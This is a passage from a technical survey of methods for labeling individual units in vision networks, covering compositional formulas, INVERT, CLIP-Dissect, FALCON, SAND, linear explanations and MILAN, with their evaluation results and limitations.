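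Longer formulas also make units look more specialized than they may be. The share of assigned labels that belonged to a single unit rose from 42% with one concept to 97% with three and 100% with ten, which Mu and Andreas interpret as significant specialization. But with 12 billion formulas available, two units will rarely get the same one, even if they behave similarly. With three concepts, three units had "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two others had "sink OR toilet OR countertop". These count as different labels, although all five units seem to respond to bathroom or kitchen fixtures.

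Of the 128 formulas, 50 consisted of related words, such as the sports grounds for unit 106. This is better evidence that the formulas are more than accidental fits, because the search rewards overlap and has no information about what the words mean. If the added concepts only fitted noise, they would rarely be related in this way.

The scores remain low in absolute terms. Let $p$ be the share of the unit's active pixels that the formula covers, and $r$ the share of the formula's pixels on which the unit is active. Then

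$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

At the average score of 0.099, $p$ and $r$ would both be 18% if they were equal. A ten-concept formula would then still miss 82% of the unit's strongest activity, and the unit would be inactive on 82% of the area that the formula describes. If the formula instead covered all of the unit's active pixels, the unit would be active on only about 10% of the formula's area.

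Mu and Andreas suggest that noisy activations, mistakes by the units, and concepts missing from Broden could account for the remainder. The annotations are another likely cause, because many of the concepts in these formulas are scenes, and a scene label covers the whole picture. If a unit were active on the playing surface in every picture of a bullring and nowhere else, and that surface filled a fifth of each picture, its IoU for "bullring" would be only 0.2. A good label can therefore have a low score, but the score doesn't show which units this applies to.

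### Formulas, accuracy and altered images

If the formulas describe something real, they should help predict what the network does. For each unit, Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy on inputs where the unit was active. Units with a higher IoU tended to be active when the network was right, with a correlation of $r = 0.31$. The correlation was stronger with longer formulas.

Mu and Andreas ran the same analysis on a language network that decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. The concepts were mostly words and parts of speech in each sentence. Here the correlation was $-0.60$, so the network was less accurate when the easily described units were active. These units had learned shortcuts. One responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence. When Mu and Andreas changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking",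 the network wrongly answered that the sentences contradicted each other. A high IoU is therefore weak evidence that a unit is useful for the task. The scene network's concepts were things that matter for recognizing scenes, but simple word rules are too crude for judging what a sentence implies.

Mu and Andreas similarly used the image formulas to make what they call copy-paste adversarial examples. The units they studied connect directly to the network's output, so they could see which units contribute most to each scene category. They then looked in a unit's formula for a concept that didn't belong to the scene, and edited it into a picture. One unit that contributes to "clean room" also responds to igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". A unit for water that isn't blue contributes to "swimming hole",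 and coloring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto".

These experiments are stronger evidence than IoU because the researchers changed the image and predicted the result. But the researchers chose the examples and gave no overall success rate. The igloo worked at most sizes and positions, while a cradle pasted into a street was less reliable at producing "fire escape". The experiments also don't isolate the unit's effect, since pasting in an igloo changes the activations of many other units. The blue water also caused errors in several networks with other architectures, which suggests a bias in the training photographs. The igloo did not, so that mistake seems specific to the network whose units the researchers had labeled.

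### INVERT: scoring without masks

Formulas built from masks require units with activation maps and images whose contents have been outlined. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) removed both requirements. Its method, INVERT, needs only one activation value per image, usually the average of the map, and labels for what each image shows. It keeps the logical formulas and the beam search but replaces IoU with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a number separates two groups.

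Suppose that $n_1$ images match a formula and $n_0$ do not. INVERT compares every matching image $x$ with every other image $y$ and counts how often the unit's activation $f_k$ is higher for $x$:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} \mathbf{1}[f_k(y) < f_k(x)].$$

A value of 1 means that every matching image activates the unit more than any non-matching image does, and 0.5 is chance level. The measure uses all activation levels, not just the top 0.5%.

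AUC has a weakness of its own, which is that it tends to favor tiny categories. A formula that matched only the single image with the highest activation would score a perfect 1. Bykov and colleagues therefore added a minimum share of images that a formula must match. For one ResNet-18 unit, they raised this minimum in steps:

| Minimum share | Formula | Share of images matched | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
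| None | recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| 0.5% | recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| 1% | public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

All three labels describe large vehicles, and the data do not determine which is right. How general the label is depends on the minimum the user chooses.

INVERT also reports a p-value from the Mann–Whitney test for whether matching images activate the unit differently from the rest. This test is easy to pass. Most of the experiments use ImageNet's 50,000 labeled validation images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. For a class of that size, an AUC of about 0.58 is significant at the usual 5% level. The search also tries many candidates for each unit, and among 1,000 classes with no connection to a unit, about 50 would pass by chance. The test can expose a label that is no better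 than a random one, but the AUC is more informative. The values in the table are much too high to be due to chance.

Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on output units, whose correct labels are known because each stands for one of the network's categories. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of these units, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. The comparison is unfair to Network Dissection, because these output units have no activation map and the masks were only rectangles around the objects. In two segmentation networks, whose outputs do have maps, the methods were almost equal, with 98.8% against 95.1% in one network and 95.2% for both in the other.

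INVERT can only find concepts that are labeled in its dataset, as a further experiment shows. It first labeled one ResNet-18 unit "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 50 pictures with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, and the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The unit contributes strongly to the category "carton", so the network was partly recognizing cartons by the writing on the pictures.

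AUC and IoU often lead to different labels for the same unit. Bykov and colleagues compared them on networks trained on scenes, including a ResNet-18 like the one Mu and Andreas had used. The results for its last convolutional layer were:

| Formula length | Chosen by IoU: mean IoU | Chosen by IoU: mean AUC | Chosen by AUC: mean IoU | Chosen by AUC: mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.837 | 0.006 | 0.896 |
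| 2 | 0.076 | 0.831 | 0.002 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 0.818 | 0.003 | 0.998 |

As the formulas chosen by IoU grew longer, they matched the unit's strongest regions better but became slightly worse at separating images by average activation. AUC fell between lengths 1 and 3 in three of the four layers tested. The two scores measure different things, so this drop doesn't prove that the longer formulas are wrong, but it shows that a formula with higher IoU doesn't necessarily describe the unit's general behavior better. The near-perfect AUC values should also be treated with caution, since they come with almost no overlap and could result from formulas that match very few images.

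### Finding the best formula

Low scores could also result from the beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) tested this in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* with an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU, up to a fixed length. To avoid scoring billions of formulas, the algorithm calculates the highest and lowest IoU that additions to a partial formula could produce. If the highest possible IoU for one formula is below the guaranteed IoU of another, it discards the first formula and everything built from it.

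The limits come from counting pixels. Suppose one concept covers 300 of a unit's active pixels and another covers 200. Joined with OR, they must cover between 300 and 500, depending on how much they overlap. If no pixel has both labels, they cover exactly 500. The algorithm therefore works fastest on datasets where labels rarely overlap.

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the results with a beam search of width 5 for formulas of up to three concepts, using Broden and three networks trained on scenes:

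| Network | Units with a different formula | Mean IoU of those units, beam search | Mean IoU of those units, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Some of the different formulas had equal scores, so beam search actually missed the highest IoU for about 7%, 23% and 28% of units. A beam of width 10, which Mu and Andreas used, might miss fewer. The gains in IoU are also tiny, so poor searching explains very little of the low IoU, and most of the gap must come from the concepts, the masks or the units themselves.

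For one unit on which the two algorithms tied, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The first formula suggests that the unit responds to ball pits only outside dining rooms, while the second excludes dining rooms only for flowers. The dataset has no picture of a ball pit in a dining room, so both formulas mark the same pixels and IoU alone gives no reason to favor either one. A formula can therefore look precise but include conditions that the dataset cannot test.

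On Broden, the optimal algorithm took about 96 minutes per ResNet-18 unit, roughly as long as a plain beam search. At that rate, the layer's 512 units would take 34 days on one graphics card. La Rosa and Gilpin also used their pixel limits to guide a beam search, which took about two minutes per unit but did not guarantee an optimal result. The optimal algorithm is slowest for units that match no concept well, and they suggest using beam search for those.

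### Open-vocabulary masks

Even a better search can't use a concept that is missing from the annotations. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replaced the fixed annotations with an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which takes any list of words from the user and marks where each one appears in an image. Bau and colleagues' segmentation model had been limited to the categories in its training data. The user can divide the list into groups such as objects, colors and parts. For each group, the model assigns every pixel the most likely concept, and a beam search combines the resulting masks into formulas. The method also searches for separate formulas for five ranges of activation.

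Switching to the model's masks lost little on scene photographs that already had human annotations. In the highest activation range, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the open-vocabulary masks and 0.070 with the human ones. The advantage was greater for a network trained to recognize bird species, for which La Rosa and Gilpin had no suitable human masks. Running this network on annotated scene photographs instead gave labels such as "pool table" and "car". The mean IoU in the highest range was 0.052 with those photographs and 0.077 with bird photographs and open-vocabulary masks.

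These scores do not show that the new labels are more accurate, because each measures agreement with a different set of masks. Even on the same scene photographs, the two sets gave the same concepts only 56% of the time in the highest range. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player". Others were mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labeled vertical tanks as arcade machines. *CoSy* notes that neither INVERT nor the original formula method depends on a second neural network for its labels. Using open-vocabulary masks loses this advantage, because they come from a segmentation model.

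La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate the formulas from 1 to 5. For the bird network, the open-vocabulary formulas scored 4.30 for relevance to the task, while formulas from a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary scored 2.59. But the fixed-vocabulary formulas scored higher for how well they matched the highlighted regions (3.83 versus 3.32). They were often just "bird", which is accurate for a picture of a bird but doesn't help tell species apart.

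Users can also revise the vocabulary after seeing the results. One unit in the scene network was labeled "trade name", although it seemed to respond to shops and shop windows. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing words, the new formula included them and its IoU rose. Users can't impose a label, because the search leaves out added words that don't fit. But if they keep adding words until the score improves, they are fitting the vocabulary to the same images used to compute the score. Testing whether the revised formula describes the unit any better would require new images.

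## Labeling units with CLIP and a word list

Every method described so far depends on annotations made by people or by a segmentation model. Oikarinen and Weng replaced the annotations with CLIP, a model that can compare any picture with any text. Their program, CLIP-Dissect, needs only a set of unlabeled pictures and a list of words, and the two don't have to come from the same dataset. Someone who wants different labels only has to edit the word list.

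CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, 2021) consists of two networks trained together on pictures and their texts. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a text into a list of the same length. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Each training step uses a batch of $N$ pictures and their $N$ texts, and training raises the similarity of the $N$ matching pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ mismatched pairs. Afterwards, a picture of a lizard should be closer to the word "lizard" than to "bicycle". CLIP can therefore sort pictures into categories it wasn't trained to recognize, by choosing the category name whose embedding is most similar to the picture's.

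### CLIP-Dissect in three steps

CLIP-Dissect uses these comparisons to interpret a unit in a different network.

1. **Compare every picture with every word.** CLIP computes an embedding $I_i$ for each probe image and an embedding $T_m$ for each word. The program stores their products in a matrix $P$, with $P_{i,m} = I_i \cdot T_m$. For 50,000 pictures and 20,000 words, the matrix has a billion entries.
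2. **Record the unit's activations.** The program runs the same pictures through the network under study and averages unit $k$'s activation map for each one. The averages form a list $q_k$ with one number per picture.
3. **Choose the word.** Each word has a column in $P$, which also has one number per picture. The label is the word whose column best matches $q_k$ under a chosen similarity function.

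The first step doesn't involve the network under study, so its results can be reused for any number of units and networks. This is partly why the program took under 4 minutes to label the units in five layers of ResNet-50. On the same graphics card, Network Dissection took more than 4 hours, and the search for logical formulas took more than 14.

### Four ways to match a word to a unit

Oikarinen and Weng tried four similarity functions. The simplest is the cosine similarity between $q_k$ and a word's column. It works poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many pictures that barely activate the unit.

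Rank reorder compares the order of the pictures instead. It rearranges the unit's activations so that the largest value goes to the picture CLIP considers most similar to the word, the second largest to the next picture, and so on. If $q'_k$ is the rearranged list, the score is

$$-\lVert q'_k - q_k \rVert_p,$$

which is zero if the unit and CLIP rank the pictures identically. Suppose that three pictures have activations of 9, 5 and 1, and CLIP ranks them first, third and second. The rearranged list is 9, 1, 5, so the last two entries are each off by 4. Oikarinen and Weng used $p = 3$, which gives a score of about −5, and considered only the 5% of pictures that activate the unit most.

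The other two functions use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more probable a word is for this unit's exemplar set than for units in general. To get probabilities, the program treats CLIP as a classifier whose categories are the words on the list:

$$p(t_m \mid x_i) = \frac{e^{aP_{i,m}}}{\sum_{n} e^{aP_{i,n}}}.$$

The constant $a$ controls how strongly the probability concentrates on the best words. For an exemplar set $B_k$, the program multiplies the word's probabilities over all the images, so a good label has to fit every one of them:

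$$p(t_m \mid B_k) = \prod_{x_i \in B_k} p(t_m \mid x_i).$$

It estimates the word's general probability, $p(t_m)$, by averaging this product over all the units in the same layer. The weighted score, WPMI, is then

$$\log p(t_m \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t_m),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for words that fit many units. Oikarinen and Weng used 28 exemplar images, $a = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.6$.

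A fixed exemplar set forces a sharp choice, since the 28th image counts fully and the 29th not at all. SoftWPMI gives each image a probability $w_{ik}$ of belonging to the set. If the image belongs, it contributes the factor $p(t_m \mid x_i)$ to the product. If it doesn't, it contributes 1 and has no effect. The expected factor is therefore

$$w_{ik}\,p(t_m \mid x_i) + (1 - w_{ik}) = 1 + w_{ik}\big(p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1\big).$$

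If the images' memberships are independent, the expected product is the product of these factors, and the score becomes

$$\sum_i \log\Big(1 + w_{ik}\big(p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1\big)\Big) - \lambda \log p(t_m),$$

with $p(t_m)$ estimated from the soft sets of the other units. In practice, $w_{ik}$ falls in a straight line from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the 100th, and is zero for all others. The other settings are $a = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$.

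Although these weights are close to 1, they limit how much a single image can lower a word's score. In WPMI, one image can reduce the product to almost zero if CLIP gives it almost no chance of matching the word. In SoftWPMI, an image's factor can't fall below $1 - w_{ik}$, which is 0.002 for the strongest image and 0.03 for the 100th. A word can therefore still be chosen if it doesn't fit a few of the images.

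A small invented case shows the effect of the general probability. Suppose that a unit has three exemplar images, and that CLIP gives "animal" a probability of 0.5 and "lizard" 0.4 for each. "Animal" fits the images slightly better. But if "animal" has a general probability of 0.05 and "lizard" 0.001, the scores with $\lambda = 1$ and full membership are

$$\log\frac{0.5^3}{0.05} \approx 0.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log\frac{0.4^3}{0.001} \approx 4.2.$$

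The unit is labeled "lizard" because that word is rarer than "animal", where rarity is measured across the layer's units and not in English. If many other units also responded to lizards, the word's general probability would rise, and above about 0.026 the label would change to "animal". A unit's label can therefore depend on the other units in its layer, even if its own behavior stays the same.

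### Tests on output units

To compare the four functions, Oikarinen and Weng labeled the output units of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The correct labels for these units are the 1,000 ImageNet category names. When the word list consists of these names, the program can choose the exact label. When the list consists of 20,000 common English words, the program often can't, because many category names are two words long, such as "sea lion". For this list, Oikarinen and Weng measured how similar the chosen word is to the category name, using a separate language model that turns texts into embeddings.

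| Similarity function | Exact matches, ImageNet pictures | Exact matches, Broden pictures | Exact matches, CIFAR-100 pictures | Similarity with 20,000 words, ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 15.9% | 5.7% | 8.5% | 0.28 |
| Rank reorder | 89.8% | 57.5% | 36.3% | 0.49 |
| WPMI | 87.0% | 47.1% | 23.8% | 0.53 |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 70.5% | 46.2% | 0.53 |

The difference between 15.9% and 95.0% comes entirely from the matching rule, since the network, the pictures and CLIP are the same. SoftWPMI's advantage over WPMI is largest on pictures unlike those the network was trained on. With ImageNet pictures and common words, WPMI is very slightly better. Oikarinen and Weng chose WPMI's settings based on results for the output units of a ResNet-50, so WPMI's scores here may be somewhat too high.

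The 95% comes from an easy test. An ImageNet output unit normally responds most strongly to pictures of its own category, so CLIP mostly has to recognize what those pictures show, and the correct name is already on the list. With the common words, the similarity between SoftWPMI's labels and the correct names falls from 0.97 to 0.53. It is lower still with smaller lists, at 0.47 for 10,000 words and 0.42 for 3,000. The 0.53 is more relevant to hidden units, because nobody has a list of correct names for them.

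CLIP-Dissect's similarity score is still well above Network Dissection's 0.30 on the same units. Part of that gap comes from Broden's vocabulary, which lacks the ImageNet categories. When CLIP-Dissect was also limited to Broden's words, its score fell to 0.42.

A comparison on a scene-trained ResNet-18 was more even. Both methods used Broden's pictures and words. Oikarinen and Weng counted only the 267 output units whose category names appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of them correctly and Network Dissection 44%, although only Network Dissection used the human labels. The lack of activation maps hurts Network Dissection less here than on object categories, because scene labels cover the whole picture.

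### Labels for hidden units

Oikarinen and Weng judged the labels for hidden units themselves. They took 50 random units from each of five layers in each of two networks, 500 in all. Two evaluators looked at the ten images that activated each unit most and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the label matched them. With "yes" counted as 1 and "maybe" as 0.5, the average was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng describe this as a good match for 65.5% of units, but the share of clear matches could be lower because two "maybe" answers count as much as one "yes". The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the units, and for only 2.4% did one answer "yes" and the other "no".

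The first layer had the best average, about 0.81 in both networks, and the third main stage of the scene network had the worst, 0.41. A larger study on Mechanical Turk found the same pattern. Raters gave the labels an average of 3.57 on a five-point scale of agreement, and gave randomly chosen words 2.61. Random words should score close to 1, so some of the raters' agreement with the real labels is probably noise too.

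SoftWPMI always returns a word, even for a unit with no describable behavior. Oikarinen and Weng therefore looked for a score below which users should ignore the label. Units above their cutoff of 0.16 had an average rating of 0.75, and units below it averaged 0.53. This difference is useful, but with an average of 0.53, the rejected labels must include many reasonable ones. By this cutoff, 78% of the units in the ImageNet network and 70% in the scene network counted as interpretable.

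Oikarinen and Weng also ran a test that did not require anyone to look at exemplar images. For each picture, they found the unit in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 that contributed most to the network's prediction. They then predicted the picture's category by choosing the category name most similar to that unit's label. This was correct for 10.3% of pictures with labels from CLIP-Dissect and 3.4% with labels from Network Dissection, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 categories. The accuracy is low partly because the most important unit often responds to something other than the category it supports. But this affects all the methods equally, so the comparison is reasonable evidence that CLIP-Dissect's labels are more informative in this layer.

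### Naming things that are not in the pictures

CLIP-Dissect can assign a concept that is missing from its probe images, which Network Dissection can't do because the overlap would be zero. Oikarinen and Weng used it to label ResNet-50's output units with the training pictures of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs that includes no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect named the correct breed for 46 of the 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of the 59 bird units. It identified the units for the little blue heron and the great white heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

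The labels depend on the units' activations as well as on CLIP, even though the pictures show no herons. CLIP has no information about a unit except which pictures activate it. If those activations were unrelated to breeds, the program would have to guess, and guessing among the 118 dog breeds would get about one unit right. The program got 46 right, which can't be luck. The activations on pictures of other things must contain information about the breed, and CLIP must find similar resemblances in the same pictures.

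However, the choice of word depends on CLIP's associations. A dolphin picture supports the label "heron" only if CLIP places it closer to that word than it places the pictures that activate other units. The program labeled 39% of the dog units correctly and the other 72 units incorrectly. We can tell which labels are wrong for output units. But a hidden unit that responds to any thin shape in front of blue water might also be labeled "heron", and a reader couldn't confirm or reject that label from its exemplar images. Such a label is best treated as a prediction, which can be tested by running pictures of herons through the network.

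### What CLIP-Dissect gets wrong

Because CLIP-Dissect discards location, CLIP matches words to the whole image, and the labels tend to describe objects and scenes. In the first layer of ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect gave the label "underwater" to a unit that probably responds to blue, and "zebra" to one that probably responds to stripes. Human annotators also labeled the first unit "underwater". CLIP-Dissect entirely missed that a third unit was active on white backgrounds. In an early layer of ResNet-50, it labeled several units "snorkeling", although they seem to respond to blue and green.

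The label "snorkeling" appears again in a later paper, *LINE*, which compares older methods' labels with those from a language model that revises its guesses. *LINE* labels one unit "aquatic biome" where older methods gave "snorkeling" or "coelenterate", and another "hen" where they gave "chicken". *LINE* chose these examples to present its own competing method, but the "snorkeling" case fits the errors that Oikarinen and Weng reported themselves.

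The labels are also limited by what CLIP has learned. Oikarinen and Weng expect the program to work poorly on networks for specialized tasks, such as classifying astronomical images, unless somebody trains a model like CLIP for that field. If CLIP confuses two things, the labels will contain the same mistake. A single word also can't describe a unit that responds to different things at different levels of activation. Oikarinen and Weng found that the labels usually fitted the top 0.1% of images, ranked by the unit's activation, but images sampled from the top 1% and 5% were often only loosely related to the label.

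Later methods still matched images to text with a model like CLIP, but changed the image input, the source of the words, or the number of words assigned to each unit.

### FALCON: captions and contrasting images

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) introduced FALCON in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*. It changes both the images and the source of the words. They mainly studied the last layer of self-supervised networks. FALCON takes the images that activate a unit above a threshold and uses gradients to find the regions responsible. It then crops the images to those regions so that CLIP can't match the rest of the scene.

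FALCON has no fixed word list. It compares each crop with the captions in LAION-400M, a huge collection of pictures and texts from the web, and keeps the five that CLIP considers most similar. It then extracts the nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases. A word's score for one crop is the highest CLIP similarity among the captions that contain it, or zero if none of the five do. The final score is the average over all crops:

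$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\ \max_{p}\ C_{x,p}(w),$$

where $T$ is the set of crops and $C_{x,p}(w)$ is the similarity between crop $x$ and caption $p$ if the caption contains $w$. Words that score above 0.08 are kept. A word therefore needs to appear in good captions for many of the crops.

For a unit that responds to komondors, a breed of dog with a corded white coat, the top words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). The highest-scoring words are the least specific, a problem SoftWPMI addresses with its general probability. FALCON instead looks for contrasting images, which barely activate this unit but activate all the other units much as the exemplar images do. It runs the same procedure on them and discards any word that appears in both lists. The contrasting images for this unit also showed white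 dogs, so FALCON discarded "white" and "dog", and the final label was "shaggy, coat, komondor, corded".

This makes the label more specific, but a discarded word may still be relevant to the unit. White dogs that fail to activate the unit show that being a white dog isn't enough, but the unit may still not respond to a shaggy, corded rug. The final words therefore describe what separates the unit's images from similar ones, and are not necessarily a complete description.

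Kalibhat and colleagues tested the labels on Mechanical Turk, where participants accepted 84% of the words they saw. For 115 units, other participants chose the best of three descriptions. They picked FALCON's 86.4% of the time, Network Dissection's 0.12% of the time, and the one from Hernandez and colleagues' captioner the rest of the time. The design of this comparison strongly favored FALCON. Participants saw the exemplar images together with FALCON's own contrasting images, and had to choose the description that fitted only the exemplars. FALCON had already removed every word that fitted both groups, while the other methods had never used the contrasting images.

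FALCON also leaves most units unlabeled. It labels a unit only if more than ten images activate it above a high threshold, and only about 20% of units in the networks studied met this condition. Some of those still had no visible theme, so Kalibhat and colleagues concluded that individual units explain less than 20% of the representation. The share depends on a threshold they chose for each network. *CoSy* therefore lists FALCON as a method for predetermined units, while CLIP-Dissect can label any unit that has a single value per image.

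To describe more of the network, Kalibhat and colleagues labeled groups of units that are active together. In a ResNet-50 trained with the self-supervised method DINO, unit 1927 responded to rockets and morel mushrooms, and unit 763 to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals. The images that strongly activated both units showed only morels. When units 763 and 1007 were active together, the images showed coral reefs. FALCON finds such groups by listing the strongly active units for each image, collecting the images that share a list, and keeping groups of more than ten images that are similar to one another according to CLIP. A group therefore counts as interpretable only if CLIP can recognize what its images have in common.

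### SAND: masks in place of crops

A crop still includes whatever lies beside the active region. In *SAND*, Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) used the unit's activation pattern to mask the image, so that CLIP receives only the parts where the unit was active. A mask can follow an irregular shape and remove an object that would otherwise lead CLIP to the wrong word. This addresses CLIP-Dissect's main weakness. If a unit is active on the white background around an object, a mask should leave only the background, whereas the full image leads CLIP to describe the object.

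As in CLIP-Dissect, CLIP then connects the remaining regions to concepts from an open vocabulary. Srinivas and colleagues checked the labels with human raters and an automatic test based on generated images, and they adapted the method to medical images. One possible drawback is that masked pictures look unlike most pictures on the web, so CLIP may recognize a patch of fur less reliably without the animal around it. If a unit responds to context, the mask could also remove what explains the response.

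### Linear Explanations: several words with weights

CLIP-Dissect, FALCON and SAND all describe the images that activate a unit most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, asked how much of a unit's effect on the network comes from those images. They set each of ResNet-50's units to zero, one at a time, and measured how this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. (The loss measures how far the network's predicted probabilities are from the right answer.) They combined the two changes into one number, $I_k(x)$, the impact of unit $k$ on image $x$. The share of the total impact that comes from the top fraction $\beta$ of images is

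$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \in \text{top } \beta} |I_k(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all } x} |I_k(x)|}.$$

| Images included, strongest first | Share of all images | Average share of the unit's impact |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% |

The 100 images that CLIP-Dissect uses account for only 1.5% of a unit's impact. Each of them matters about 7.6 times as much as an average image, but there are 49,900 others. The measure adds up absolute changes, so thousands of tiny effects can outweigh a few large ones. Someone who only wants to know what a unit responds to most clearly may not care about these tiny effects. Still, a label based on the strongest images gives little information about most of what the unit does.

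The alternative is to predict the unit's activation on every image, using a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x).$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ appears in image $x$. It can come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. In CLIP-Dissect, the probabilities of all the words for an image add up to 1, so "dog" and "ball" have to share the probability for a picture of a dog with a ball. SigLIP was trained to judge each picture-text pair separately, so both words can have a probability close to 1. Oikarinen and Weng adjusted SigLIP's output on ImageNet, where they knew the correct labels, to make the probabilities realistic.

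The program first fits weights for all the concepts on 70% of the images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a short description by adding one concept at a time. At each step it tries the ten highest-weighted concepts not yet included and keeps the one that improves the prediction most. It stops after ten concepts, or when no addition raises the correlation between the unit's predicted and actual activations by more than 0.02 on a separate 10% of the images. The last 20% are reserved for testing.

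CLIP-Dissect labeled one ResNet-50 unit "lobster". Its linear explanation is

$$4.02 \times \text{seafood} + 3.81 \times \text{crustacean} + 3.47 \times \text{wind instrument} + 0.44.$$

If SigLIP gave a picture of a lobster 0.9 for "crustacean" and 0.6 for "seafood", the predicted activation would be about 6.3. A picture of a flute with 0.9 for "wind instrument" would get about 3.6. The formula therefore predicts a weaker response to the flute, which a single-word label would miss entirely. Unit 136 in the same layer has a similar split. Pictures of snow and skiing activate it most strongly, and pictures of dogs and similar animals activate it less.

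To score an explanation, Oikarinen and Weng predicted the activations on the test images with a different SigLIP model and calculated their correlation with the real activations. A single-word label counts as a formula with one concept.

| Network and training images | CLIP-Dissect | Linear, human labels | Linear, SigLIP | Average concepts per unit with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
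| ResNet-18, scenes | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 4.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 1.5 |

Several concepts can fit a unit better than one, so some of the gain is expected. But length can't explain all of it, because the formulas for the two vision transformers (ViT) average fewer than two concepts and still at least double CLIP-Dissect's score. Choosing concepts by how well they predict all the activations, not only the strongest, probably helps too. This criterion also matches how the explanations are scored, which gives the method an advantage over one designed for the strongest images.

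Using related models to write and score the explanations also raises the scores. When a CLIP model did the scoring, the ResNet-50 result for the SigLIP version fell from 0.38 to 0.30, but CLIP-Dissect still scored only 0.17. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that linear explanations were the best overall in a 2025 comparison that used human raters instead of a scoring model.

The choice of concept list affects this method too, and a longer list isn't always better. The 20,000 common words gave a correlation of 0.36 on ResNet-50, slightly below the 0.38 from a list of 8,438 concepts that included the ImageNet categories and Broden's labels. The method is also much slower than CLIP-Dissect. It takes about four seconds per unit, so labeling the 3,904 units in the five ResNet-50 layers would take more than four hours.

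Even the best explanations leave most of a unit's behavior unexplained, since a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the variation in activations. In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. A perfect explanation would score 1, and always predicting the unit's average activation would score 0. Linear explanations scored 0.073 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.022.

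Like CLIP-Dissect, the method ignores location, which makes early layers harder to describe. In the first main stage of ResNet-50, the correlation drops to 0.23. Oikarinen and Weng expect better models to improve the explanations and the scoring, but they believe much of the shortfall is because many units have no short description.

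## Captioners trained on human descriptions of units

One unit in a scene-classifying network is active on grass near animals but not on other grass. Most vocabularies include "grass" and "animal", but a weighted sum of the two leaves out the relation between them. Mu and Andreas's formulas also leave it out, because "grass AND animal" marks only pixels that have both labels, and an animal doesn't share its pixels with the grass around it. A person looking at the images that activate the unit most strongly could write "grass near animals".

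In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues paid people to describe thousands of units and used their descriptions to train a captioner, a model that writes a description of its input images. They named the method MILAN, short for mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons. It has no fixed list of labels, and once trained it can describe units in networks that nobody has annotated.

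### Sixty thousand descriptions

Existing collections of captions were unsuitable because each caption covers the main content of a single picture. A unit may respond to an edge, a color or a spatial relation that recurs across many pictures. Hernandez and colleagues therefore built their own collection, MILANNOTATIONS, from seven networks:

| Network | Task | Training images | Units described |
|---|---|---|---|
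| AlexNet | Classification | ImageNet (objects) | 1,152 |
| AlexNet | Classification | Places365 (scenes) | 1,376 |
| ResNet-152 | Classification | ImageNet | 3,904 |
| ResNet-152 | Classification | Places365 | 3,904 |
| BigGAN | Generating images | ImageNet | 3,744 |
| BigGAN | Generating images | Places365 | 4,992 |
| DINO, a vision transformer | Learning without labels | ImageNet | 1,200 |

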